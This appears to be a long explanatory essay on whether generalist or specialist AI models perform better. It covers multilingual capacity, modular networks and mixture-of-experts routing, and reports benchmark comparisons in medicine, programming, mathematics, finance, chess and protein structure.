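Rahbar trained the model on every number of languages from one to twelve. The average score over ten of the languages was 0.312 when the model learned one language, 0.316 when it learned two, and 0.191 when it learned all twelve, a drop of about 40% from the peak. English fell from 0.384 to 0.088. The average drop was about 52% when Rahbar capped the total amount of training data, so more data softened the decline but did not prevent it.

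That result may mean that the network was full, but training was also short. Every run stopped after at most 8,000 steps of 256 tokens, or about 2 million tokens. This is enough to go through the English examples 58 times, but the examples for all twelve languages only about seven times. Adding data without adding steps cannot make up for that. Allen-Zhu and Li found that networks store much less when they see each fact less often, and the same may have happened here. Rahbar acknowledges that the experiment does not separate the effect of reduced practice from a lack of capacity or interference between languages. Longer runs or a larger model would help to tell them apart.

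In Spanish and Italian, which Rahbar left out of the average, the model always did worse than copying, but training it with other languages narrowed the gap. Spanish scored −0.847 alone and −0.387 with nine other languages. The Spanish examples contain only about 550 words that need changing and the Italian ones about 920, the two lowest counts of any language, so Spanish and Italian probably stood to benefit most from being trained with others.

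### Thirty extra dimensions for 7,000 languages

Bafna and colleagues also proved that one kind of room is hardly a constraint at all. Their proof concerns an *embedding*, the list of numbers with which a network represents a text. They required three things of it:

- Each language must preserve the same order of similarity between concepts. If "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" in English, the same must hold for the German words.
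- A word must be closer to its translations than to any word for a different concept.
- Different words must stay a minimum distance apart, even if they mean the same thing. Without this rule a network could put all translations at the same point.

To meet these conditions, Bafna and colleagues give each word two lists of numbers, one for its concept and one as a tag for its language. If both lists have the same magnitude as vectors, the similarity between two words is the average of their concept similarity and their tag similarity.

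Suppose the concepts dog and cat have a similarity of 0.6, and the English and German tags have a similarity of 0.8. Then the similarity between "dog" and its German translation "Hund" is (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9. For "dog" and "cat" it is (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.8, and for "dog" and "Katze" it is (0.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.7, so the translation is the closest, as required. The scheme works as long as any two tags are more alike than any two concepts, but not identical.

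The number of such tags that fit into a network grows exponentially with its dimensions, so the dimensions it needs grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Thirty extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, which is roughly all there are. Even the small pixel model of Kesen and colleagues has 768 dimensions.

The proof assumes that all languages express the same concepts with the same relations between them, which makes languages an easy case. Tasks such as protein folding and laundry share far less. The proof also covers only representation capacity. A network still has to store in its weights how each language's words and grammar map to the right embedding, and the proof sets no limit on how many parameters that takes. The 30 extra dimensions are therefore consistent with the 1.4 times as many parameters that Longpre and colleagues calculated for a fourfold increase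 in languages.

### Text together with images and speech

The same choice between shared and separate weights arises in models that handle pictures or speech as well as text. In 2023, Aghajanyan and colleagues proposed formulas for combinations of media in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*. Longpre and colleagues explain that these formulas cover two media at a time, much as a transfer score covers two languages. In 2025, Shukor and colleagues extended the approach to mixtures of several kinds of data, in both language models and models that combine media.

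Size seems to help here as well. Foroutan and colleagues cite *Meta CLIP 2* (Chuang and colleagues, 2025), which studied models that match pictures with captions in many languages and found that the curse of multilinguality disappears in larger models.

Pixel models help show how much of a network is used for visual processing, since they have to recognise the writing before they can interpret it. Kesen and colleagues tested how much information each layer held about simple features of a sentence, such as its length. The results stopped improving after three or four layers in the 12-layer models and after the ninth layer in the 24-layer model. Information about grammar emerged mostly in later layers, whereas XLM-R, which receives tokens instead of images, already had much of this information in its first few layers.

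The large pixel model averaged 76.1 on five groups of language tests, compared with 78.2 for the slightly smaller XLM-R. Reading text as images may explain some of that gap, but XLM-R had also trained on far more text. The pixel model did better in scripts that neither model had seen, such as N'Ko and Tibetan. XLM-R's vocabulary has hardly any tokens for these scripts, so it did little better than guessing, while the pixel model could still use the shapes of the characters.

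## Can one network keep specialised parts inside it?

A network that does two tasks doesn't have to use every weight for both. In *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989) tested whether dividing a network between its tasks helps it learn them. The idea came from primate brains, which identify objects along one pathway and process spatial information along another.

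*Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks* (Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi, 2000) describes a network that had to identify both a pattern and its position on a grid of 5 × 5 pixels. There were nine patterns and nine positions, giving 81 combinations. The network had 25 input units, 18 hidden units, nine outputs for "what" and nine for "where". In the shared version, every hidden unit connected to all 18 outputs. In the divided versions, some hidden units connected only to the "what" outputs and the rest only to the "where" outputs.

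The best division gave 14 hidden units to "what", the harder task, and four to "where". It did much better than the shared version, and its final error was practically zero. But Rueckl and colleagues found that dividing the network helped only in some circumstances, and both groups needed enough units. According to O'Reilly, Kosslyn and colleagues (1990), in *Receptive Field Characteristics That Allow Parietal Lobe Neurons to Encode Spatial Properties*, Rueckl and colleagues measured the error after a fixed amount of training. The result therefore concerns how quickly the networks learned, which may differ from how much they could eventually hold.

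The shared network had 774 weights (25 × 18 between the input and hidden units and 18 × 18 between the hidden and output units), while the divided network had only 612. The shared network could have copied the divided one exactly by setting the other 162 weights to zero, so a lack of capacity can't explain why it did worse. Di Ferdinando and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient conflict between the two tasks.

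### A different loss reverses the result

In *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, Bullinaria returned to the same task and used simulated evolution to look for the best design. Each population had 100 networks, which passed on their learning rates and how their hidden units were divided, but not their trained weights. Networks that learned all 81 images in fewer passes had more offspring.

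The populations evolved fully divided networks with squared error, the loss used in 1989, but fully shared ones with *cross-entropy*, which measures loss by the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The shared networks trained with cross-entropy also learned significantly faster than the divided ones trained with squared error.

The two losses differ in how strongly they correct a bad mistake. For an output o between 0 and 1 and a target t, the correction is proportional to

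squared error: (t − o) × o(1 − o)

cross-entropy: t − o

Suppose the target is 1 and the output is 0.01. The correction is 0.99 with cross-entropy but only about 0.0098 with squared error, so squared error barely corrects the worst mistakes. In a shared network, training on one task can push the other task's outputs to such values, and squared error then tends to leave them there. When Bullinaria added 0.1 to o(1 − o), which would raise the correction in this example to about 0.11, evolution favoured sharing even with squared error.

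Dividing the network therefore helped in 1989 largely because of a weakness in the training method. With cross-entropy, sharing remained best at every network size Bullinaria tried, from nine hidden units (the fewest that could do the task) to 1,000.

Division became the better choice again when connections were scarce. Bullinaria limited the fraction of possible connections between layers in networks with 72 hidden units. Once the limit fell to half, hardly any hidden units served both tasks. A fully divided network needs exactly half of the possible connections between the hidden and output units, because each hidden unit connects to nine of the 18 outputs. Real brains have far fewer than half of all possible connections, which may be one reason they have separate pathways.

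A fixed division of hidden units between tasks also has to be a good one. When Di Ferdinando and colleagues used evolution to choose the division and gradient descent to set the weights, the networks had about 12 hidden units for "what", five for "where" and one for both, with a total error of 1.6. When they used evolution to set the weights as well, the error stayed around 40. In seven of those ten runs, the easier "where" task ended up with more units than "what". Networks in early generations had reproduced mainly because they did well at "where", and later mutations did not reassign the units to "what". Poor division was only part of the problem, since the other three runs also had high errors.

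### Networks that divide themselves

Bullinaria notes that ordinary gradient descent tends to spread the work over all the hidden units, so separate parts do not usually form by themselves. Later work on larger networks found an exception. In 2022, Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained networks of the same design to recognise either faces or objects. According to *A tale of two lexica*, each network did worse than the other at the task it had not been trained on.

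Dobs and colleagues then trained one network on both face and object recognition. It did about as well as the two separate networks, and it had divided itself between the tasks without being instructed to. Disabling the parts that mattered most for faces harmed face recognition much more than object recognition, and the reverse held for objects. The separation was weaker for some other categories. The result was influential, but it covered only particular tasks and designs, and it left open when to expect a network to divide itself.

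In *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi (2026) studied networks whose correct response to an input depends on the context, as when the same word needs a different translation in a legal text and a recipe. These networks developed separate groups of units only when the input was low-dimensional, meaning that a few numbers could describe it. A likely reason is that a high-dimensional input already keeps different situations distinct, so separate groups are less necessary.

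They also found that two functions can use the same units but depend on directions of activity at right angles to each other, much as two features can share a layer without interfering. A network may therefore keep its functions separate even if no individual unit can be identified as a "face unit". Michaud and colleagues may have seen a similar separation when they pruned Llama for Python and found no distinct set of Python neurons, though their result also fits a model that uses the same method for many tasks.

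In Johnston and Fusi's experiments, networks with separate parts quickly learned new tasks that were related to the old ones, while networks without separate parts learned unrelated tasks more quickly. A developer who doesn't know what a system will have to learn next may therefore have a reason to avoid dividing it too strictly.

### How a mixture of experts works

Developers can also build separate parts into a network, so that training determines what each part learns. Jacobs and Jordan (1990), in *A Competitive Modular Connectionist Architecture*, made several networks compete for the training examples, so that each learned different examples. They tested the design on a what-and-where task. A year later, Jacobs, Jordan and Barto used the same task to study *mixtures of experts*, in which an extra network sets how much each of the others contributes.

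In a modern language model, the "experts" are small sub-networks inside a layer. Each token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, h, and the layer processes it in four steps:

1. A *router*, which is a small table of weights, turns h into one score for each expert.
2. The layer selects the experts with the highest scores and skips the others.
3. Each selected expert calculates its own output from h.
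4. The layer adds up these outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

As a formula, the output is

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(h)

where the sum runs over the selected experts, Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is its share. For example, suppose four experts get scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the layer uses the best two. In a common method, each share is proportional to e raised to the score, so the first expert gets 73% and the second 27%.

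Gradient descent adjusts the router and the selected experts together to reduce the loss, without labels for which expert should handle law or chemistry. If raising an expert's share would have lowered the loss on a token, training raises its score for similar tokens. A token does not update the experts that the router did not select for it, so tasks that use different experts cannot overwrite each other's expert weights. They can still interfere in the rest of the network, which every token uses.

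Routing can go wrong if a few experts get nearly all the tokens while the others learn little. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty for uneven use, which also spreads work evenly across the hardware. A penalty that is too strict works against specialisation, because an expert in a rare subject should be idle most of the time.

Qwen3-235B, an open model that Alibaba released in 2025, shows how much the design saves. It has 235 billion parameters but uses about 22 billion for each token. Each of its 94 layers has 128 experts and selects eight of them, or one in sixteen. From these figures we can work out roughly where the parameters are:

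| Part of the model | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 227 billion | 14 billion |
| Everything else | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Total | 235 billion | 22 billion |

An ordinary network with 22 billion parameters would need about as much arithmetic per token as Qwen3-235B, but it would have less than a tenth as many weights to store what it learned. Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixtures of experts store less per parameter than ordinary networks, by a factor of 1.3 in their test. If that factor holds here, Qwen3-235B could store about eight times as many facts as the ordinary network. This is a long extrapolation from models with at most half a billion parameters.

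The saving applies to arithmetic but not to memory, because the router may select any expert for the next token, so all of them have to be available. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3-235B takes up 470 gigabytes, compared with 44 for the ordinary network. This trade-off is reasonable for a company that answers thousands of questions at once on the same machines, but poor for someone who wants to run a model on a laptop.

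### What do the experts specialise in?

The name "expert" suggests that one sub-network specialises in medicine and another in law. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DBES* by recording which experts several open models used for nine collections of text, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine, law, finance and programming.

Their first measure is how unevenly a model uses its experts within a subject. It is 0 if the model uses all experts equally, and rises as use concentrates in fewer of them. Their second measure, *domain isolation*, compares the pattern of expert use in one subject with those in all the others. It is 0 if the patterns are the same and 1 if the subjects have no experts in common. If one subject's tokens are split equally between experts 1 and 2, and another's between experts 2 and 3, the isolation is 0.5.

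| Subject | Unevenness, Qwen3-235B | Unevenness, DeepSeek-R1 | Isolation, Qwen3-235B | Isolation, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Law | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Mathematics | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Science | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Finance | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| General knowledge | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The subject of a text clearly affects which experts are used, especially in Qwen3-235B. If the unevenness score uses natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.99 is equivalent to spreading medical text evenly over about 48 of the 128 experts in a layer. General knowledge has the lowest isolation, which makes sense because that collection mixes several subjects. But no subject comes close to having its own experts, and the overlap is particularly large in DeepSeek-R1, which selects eight of 256 experts per layer. Even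 its score for medicine is equivalent to an even spread over nearly 190 experts.

The active experts also change too often to work like human specialists. Wang and colleagues looked at runs of five tokens in Qwen3-235B and found that at least one expert stayed active throughout in about 3% of them. The figure would be close to 100% if, for example, a medical expert handled medical text from beginning to end. The observed rate is still about 32 times what they would expect if the router chose experts independently for each token, and it was slightly higher for names and technical terms. The router evidently responds to something that lasts beyond a single token, but the words in a phrase such as "machine learning" can still go to quite different experts.

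Other research that Wang and colleagues review is consistent with this. Some studies linked the choice of expert to parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Others found a handful of sub-networks, called "super experts", whose removal makes the whole model collapse, so they are hardly narrow specialists.

Some of the paper's numbers should be treated with caution. It gives the unevenness of Qwen3-235B as 2.34 in a later test, more than twice the highest value in the main results. Its "stiffness" score, which is meant to describe the router, halves each time the number of random draws used to estimate it doubles. A score that depends so directly on the number of draws is weak evidence about the model, though the paper presents the halving as convergence. The main finding of partial overlap doesn't rely on that score.

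Wang and colleagues also call specialisation "necessary but not sufficient" for good performance. Their own comparison gives little support for "necessary". Across three models, more specialised routing was associated with better results in programming and mathematics, but the relationship was neutral or negative elsewhere. Three models are too few to settle the question.

### Training specialists first and merging them afterwards

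Some developers now train specialist models separately and then combine what they have learned in one model. For DeepSeek-V3.2, a general language model described in a 2025 report, DeepSeek started with one general base model and used a large amount of reinforcement learning to make a specialist for each of several domains, including mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and search. The specialists then produced training answers in their own domains, and a single model learned from all of them, which is a form of distillation with several teachers.

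According to DeepSeek, the merged model performed only marginally below the specialists, and further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap. DeepSeek gave no figure for the gap, and the merged model's final round of training makes the comparison less even. Still, all the models came from the same base, so if the merged model nearly matched every specialist, a network of that size could hold almost everything the specialists had gained.

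One plausible reason to train on the domains separately is that they need different checkers and training settings, which a developer can adjust more easily in separate runs. The merging stage then mixes the domains, which avoids the overwriting that training on them one after another would cause. Specialisation helps here by producing good examples, even though the developer ultimately wants a generalist.

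Wang and colleagues tried to strengthen specialists inside a single model instead. They took Qwen3-30B, a smaller mixture of experts, and identified groups of experts that it already used consistently for medicine or law. They trained it on text from these fields, with an extra loss term that favoured routing to those experts. Accuracy in the two fields rose from 66% to 94.48%, and scores on general tests rose by 10% on average.

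This suggests that a model can become much better in one field without losing its breadth. It is weaker evidence that the routing caused the improvement, because the model also trained on about 4.5 billion tokens of specialised text, which would probably have raised its accuracy with any routing. Khan's grouped adapters give a similar reason for doubt, since random groups did nearly as well as sensible ones.

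### Does routing concede the argument?

Goldfeder and colleagues describe routing as "a technological acknowledgment of this limitation", the limitation being that unrelated tasks compete when they share all their weights. They argue that a mixture of experts only looks general and does well because it consists of specialised parts, so its success is evidence for specialisation. They draw a parallel with living things, where a generalist organism has traits for many environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them.

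This argument has some merit. Developers would have little reason to build routers if sharing every weight for every token were the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Dobs and colleagues also found that a network can develop separate parts even when its design doesn't require them, which suggests that separation is sometimes useful in its own right.

The main reason for using a mixture of experts is to reduce computation. An ordinary network with 235 billion parameters would need more than ten times as much arithmetic per token as Qwen3-235B. If computation were unlimited, Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that the ordinary network would store slightly more, despite sharing all its weights. Similarly, Bullinaria found that on the what-and-where task, dividing the network worked better when connections were scarce, but sharing worked better when they were plentiful. Routing is therefore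 good evidence that using every weight every time is wasteful, but much weaker evidence that tasks harm each other when they share weights.

The parts of a mixture of experts are also poor examples of specialists in the ordinary sense. They train together and depend on layers that every task uses, and most of them handle text from many subjects. Nobody could remove the medical experts from DeepSeek-R1 and use them as a standalone medical model. A chatbot that calls a separate chess engine is a better example of a system built from specialists, because the engine works without the chatbot.

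The other reading is more useful for someone choosing between one system and many. A mixture of experts is a single system that learns from all the data, and a user can ask it about contracts and proteins without knowing which experts it will select. If it matches a protein specialist at proteins, its breadth has not reduced its performance on that task, whatever happens inside it. A routed system that predicted how proteins fold and folded laundry as well as the specialists would be a counterexample to Goldfeder and colleagues' advice to keep those jobs separate, even if it confirmed their view of how such a system must work.

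Their proposed mechanism is also hard to test as stated. They make an exception for generalists that specialise internally, but almost any large network has some parts that matter more for one task than another. Unless they say beforehand how much separation counts, they can attribute any generalist's success to internal specialisation. Domain isolation is one way to make the claim precise. If generalists need internal specialisation to keep up with specialists, models with low isolation should fall behind more often than models with high isolation, given similar size and training. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B would be natural models to start with, though a fair test would need many more.

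## Which wins in direct comparisons today?

Comparisons between finished products rarely control for much beyond the test questions. Companies seldom publish the size of their models or the data and compute used to train them, and the maker of the winning system has often run the test. The results are still useful because people have to choose between these systems, and the winner varies by field.

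### Medicine

In a June 2026 Nature Medicine study, Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health and his colleagues compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two chatbots designed for doctors. The general models did better in all three tests, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. Two of the tests used 500 items each: MedQA, which has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and HealthBench, which measures how well answers agree with the judgement of expert clinicians.

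| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500, which may well be chance. The gap on HealthBench is much larger. In the third test, 12 clinicians judged answers to 100 real questions from doctors without knowing which system wrote each answer. They usually rated the general models above the clinical tools, which did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search.

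Every system answered the same questions, but we know little about how the systems differ because the makers of the clinical tools do not disclose their base models or training methods. Either tool may run on an older general model with medical sources attached. If so, the study is partly a comparison of older and newer general models.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. The researchers had added the 100 real questions after peer reviewers objected that general models train on the answers to MedQA and HealthBench. Two outside experts found those questions the most convincing part of the study. One of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, also pointed out that general models write more fluently, which helps them when doctors rank whole answers. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and claimed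 that the researchers had earlier asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann stands by the results and says the researchers disclosed their relevant interests.

Spichak also reports on a later preprint in which OpenEvidence won. In it, 149 doctors compared answers to 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence. They preferred OpenEvidence to Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on all five criteria, and its win rate was 25 to 39 percentage points higher than its loss rate. It also won on 187 questions from HealthBench. OpenEvidence helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the doctors.

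Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, so better general models can't explain the reversal. The questions may explain part of it, since doctors probably ask OpenEvidence the questions they expect it to answer well. Two of the criteria, source quality and how easily a reader can check the sources, also suit a tool that specialises in references. But OpenEvidence also won on accuracy and on HealthBench questions, so neither explanation is complete. The company may also have improved OpenEvidence between the studies.

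Adam Rodman, the other outside expert, uses both kinds of system. He looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes difficult cases to a general model for a second opinion.

### A radiologist's own style

A specialised model won more clearly at a narrower medical task. Radiologists end a report on a scan with an *impression*, a short summary of the findings for other doctors. *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared impressions written by the original radiologist, a custom model from the company Rad AI, and GPT-4.1 for each of 200 CT scans of cancer patients. The table gives average ratings from the original radiologists, who did not know the source of each impression.

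| | Radiologist | Rad AI | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (1 to 3) | 2.85 | 2.88 | 2.87 |
| Completeness (1 to 3) | 2.87 | 2.74 | 2.95 |
| Conciseness (1 to 3) | 2.75 | 2.84 | 1.30 |
| Average length in words | 41 | 34 | 75 |

When these radiologists chose a favourite for each case, Rad AI's share was 39.5 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's. Among independent radiologists, the gap was 30 points. Oncologists, who use the reports to treat patients, had no significant preference and found GPT-4.1 slightly clearer. So the specialist model won because radiologists like short impressions, and it was no more correct than the general model.

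Both models received the same findings and background information. However, Rad AI had fine-tuned its model on two to five years of earlier reports from each of the four radiologists, while GPT-4.1 saw no examples of their work. Phadke and colleagues acknowledge that better prompting or fine-tuning might change the result.

The study also has a commercial interest behind it, as its authors come from Rad AI and the Moffitt Cancer Center. TechTarget's *Why radiologists prefer domain-specific AI over generic AI* identifies one of them, Andrew Del Gaizo, as a chief medical information officer at Rad AI. He told TechTarget that GPT-4.1 tended to be wordy even when asked to be as concise as possible.

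### When the medical model has a general twin

MedGemma allows a better-matched comparison because each version has a general counterpart of the same size. Google made it by training its general Gemma 3 models further on medical data. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma did only slightly worse than its counterparts on general tests. It also beat much larger general models on tasks with medical images, although those models had no comparable training on these images.

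General models are more competitive on text questions. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, the largest MedGemma often came second, but the other medical models did not beat several of the general ones. The researchers warn that the models also differed in age, size and amount of training, so the result does not show that medical fine-tuning is useless. They suggest that fine-tuning on a narrow range of texts may make a model worse at open-ended questions and cause it to lose some general reasoning ability.

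Such comparisons can quickly become outdated. *GastroGPT* describes a model for diseases of the digestive system, which its developers tested against GPT-4, Bard and Claude on ten simulated cases. Blinded experts gave it an average of 8.1 out of 10, compared with 5.2 for GPT-4 and 7.0 for Claude. Ten cases is a small sample, and all three general models are now several generations old.

### Programming contests

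OpenAI has compared a specialist with both the general model it came from and a later general model. The specialist, o1-ioi, competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. As *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains, OpenAI started with o1, a general model that reasons at length before it answers, and gave it further reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems. OpenAI then added a selection method that its engineers had designed by hand:

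1. Split each problem into the subtasks that earn points.
2. Have the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. Run the programs on 256 test inputs that the model has also generated, and group programs that give identical outputs.
4. Score each group, with penalties for programs that fail tests.
5. Submit up to 50 programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a newer general model trained with much more reinforcement learning. The selection method was far simpler. o3 wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce. The table also gives ratings on simulated contests from the website CodeForces.

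| System | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 score with 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | |
| o1-ioi, without a selection method | 1807 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection method | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

o1-ioi would have averaged 156 points with 50 randomly chosen submissions. A gold medal required about 360 points, so o3 would have won one, but o1-ioi was far short.

On CodeForces, the specialist beat the general model it was built from by 541 rating points, but the next general model beat the specialist by 510. Most of the specialist's gain came from the selection method, and only 134 points came from the extra training.

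When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 362.14 without any selection method. It could therefore write programs good enough for a gold medal, but it could not reliably identify them. The newer o3 did more of the selection itself. For some problems, it wrote a slow program that was easy to get right and used it to check the answers of a faster one. This strategy emerged during reinforcement learning and was not programmed by engineers.

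Both systems faced the same contest rules and problems, but their training compute differed. OpenAI tested o3 after the contest, though it says the model's training data predates the contest. o3 may also have had a lot of programming practice during reinforcement learning, so its success is better evidence that a system doesn't need hand-designed strategies than that it doesn't need to practise the task.

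Hand-designed selection can still help a weaker general model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar method with gpt-oss-120b, a general model whose weights anyone can download. The system generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour and ranked the groups, and it reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 olympiad. Its specialised part is outside the network, so it uses none of the network's capacity.

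By late 2026, general models also led in everyday programming, at least in user votes. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from a Chinese technology site, reports votes from Arena, where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. In the week of 16 to 22 November, general-purpose models took all ten top places for building web pages and other user interfaces. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1824 points and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1819, a difference within the margin of error. These votes measure what users prefer, which isn't always the most correct code.

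### The Mathematical Olympiad

In mathematics, general systems caught up with specialists within a year. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind used two specialised systems. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 solves geometry problems. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Experts had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days.

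In 2025 a version of Gemini, Google DeepMind's general language model, solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This version reasons at greater length and had some extra training in mathematics. It read the problems in ordinary language, kept to the contest's time limit of 4.5 hours per session, and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general model.

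This comparison is loose because the two years had different problems and the newer systems benefited from a year of progress. Specialists had also improved. Aristotle, Harmonic's Lean-based system, solved five of the 2025 problems too. General models had matched the specialist on the number of problems solved, but Aristotle still had the advantage that a computer could check its proofs.

### Finance

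BloombergGPT, announced in March 2023, was an early test of whether a large company should train its own specialist model from scratch. Bloomberg trained the 50-billion-parameter model on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. In Bloomberg's tests, it beat open general models of similar size on financial tasks and did about as well on general tasks.

BloombergGPT did much worse against GPT-4, the best general model of the time. GPT-4 came out the same month and outscored it on most of the public financial tests that researchers tried with both. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's size or training compute, but both were probably much larger than BloombergGPT's. Specialisation therefore seems to help when models are similar in size, but the comparison with GPT-4 suggests that greater scale can outweigh that advantage.

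Later specialists have usually started from a general model. Fin-R1, which Chinese researchers released in 2025, is a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 trained to reason about finance using examples written by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger general model. Fin-R1 beat DeepSeek-R1 on two sets of calculations from company reports, but scored slightly lower on average across five financial tests. A small specialist can therefore come close to the general model it learned from, and sometimes beat it, when both the task and the examples are narrow.

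### Chess

Specialists have a very large lead in chess. Stockfish, the best-known chess engine, has a rating of around 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, according to Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*. Ratings on the Elo scale predict results by the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference in rating and a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 800 points gives an expected score of 0.99.

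General language models have improved quickly at chess from a very low level. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 of them, and the best reached a rating of about 758. Ten months later, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimated ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ratings from different groups of players are not directly comparable, but the rise is too large for this to explain all of it.

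Bhaskar and colleagues also built a specialist called QUEEN, which has about 4 billion parameters and explains its moves in words. From 32 games against engines of different strengths, they estimated its rating at 2697, just below the median grandmaster's 2730 on the same scale. By the formula, QUEEN should score about 95% against Gemini and 97% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

QUEEN combines a general language model with 3 billion parameters and Leela, a chess network with 240 million. Leela processes the 64 squares of the board, and extra layers pass its internal numbers to the language model. Bhaskar and colleagues first trained these extra layers on questions about the board, then taught the system to write explanations from examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol. They then repeated a cycle seven times. QUEEN analysed its three most promising moves and the positions after them, another language model combined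 the analyses into one explanation, and QUEEN learned to produce that explanation directly. Stockfish filtered out bad moves along the way.

The system needed the chess network, Leela, to play well. Before the seven cycles, the system had a rating of 1782. A version that received the same positions as text, without Leela, had a rating of only 514, the same as a model that lost all 32 of its games. The text contained all the information on the board, so the difference must come from how Leela represents it. QUEEN still plays worse than Leela alone, which Bhaskar and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of putting Leela's knowledge into words.

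General models still scored higher than QUEEN for using chess concepts well and avoiding invented ones in their explanations. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, QUEEN scored 2.76 out of 5, Gemini 3.30 and GPT-5.6 Sol itself 3.61. GPT-5.6 Sol may have favoured its own style, but it also rated Gemini well above QUEEN. An engine is the better choice for finding the best move, but a learner who wants a clear explanation of a familiar idea may do better with a general model.

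### Puzzles are narrower than games

A specialist's skill can be narrow even within chess. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) reports that C1, a family of small models fine-tuned on chess puzzles, outperformed its teacher, the general model Gemini 3 Flash, on them. But the 4-billion-parameter C1 was the model that lost all 32 games in the test by Bhaskar and colleagues. Each puzzle has one right answer that usually wins something at once, so C1's training had not prepared it for real games, where most positions have no such answer.

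Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, made the same point with KinGPT, a network of 25 million parameters. Tang trained one version on 13.4 million positions, nearly all from puzzles, each paired with its best move. In puzzles that require checkmate within three moves, it found a correct move in 84.6% of positions. ChessGPT, a general model of 3 billion parameters that other researchers had fine-tuned on chess games, puzzles and articles, found one in 27.9%. Another version of KinGPT, trained only on complete games between engines, found a correct move in 2.2% of the puzzle positions. This second version had far less training data, about 55,000 positions, but Tang considers the results evidence that such models match patterns from their training and do not learn chess in general.

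KinGPT suggests that too little practice is a more likely reason than a lack of capacity for large language models to fail at these chess puzzles. If 25 million parameters are enough for most of the puzzles, a model with hundreds of billions should have room for them too. A common explanation for language models' weakness at chess, given in an essay republished by O'Reilly, is that nearly all their parameters and training compute serve abilities that are useless in chess. Of these two factors, compute is the more plausible.

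A general model can also use a chess engine without storing any chess knowledge itself. Tang had Stockfish check the moves of RedPajama, a general model with 3 billion parameters, and explain why it rejected a move. With this feedback and up to ten attempts, RedPajama's success rate on chess puzzles rose from 1.2% to 21.2%, compared with 2.0% for ten attempts without feedback. The engine supplied most of the skill, since it solves nearly all these puzzles on its own.

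### Proteins and weather

AlphaFold is a stronger example of specialisation than most, because its input and output differ so much from ordinary text. AlphaFold 2, which transformed the field in 2020, takes a protein's amino acid sequence and related sequences from other species. If two positions in the sequence tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein. The network uses such clues to work out the position of every atom. It learned from well over 100,000 structures determined by experiment.

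No chatbot working from text alone comes close to AlphaFold at predicting protein structures, but the systems differ in both data and design, so a comparison within the field is more informative. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also covers DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. In its developers' tests, it predicted how drugs attach to proteins better than traditional tools made only for that purpose, despite its broader training. Intern-S1-Pro, a general model, also beat a much smaller biology specialist on protein fluorescence.

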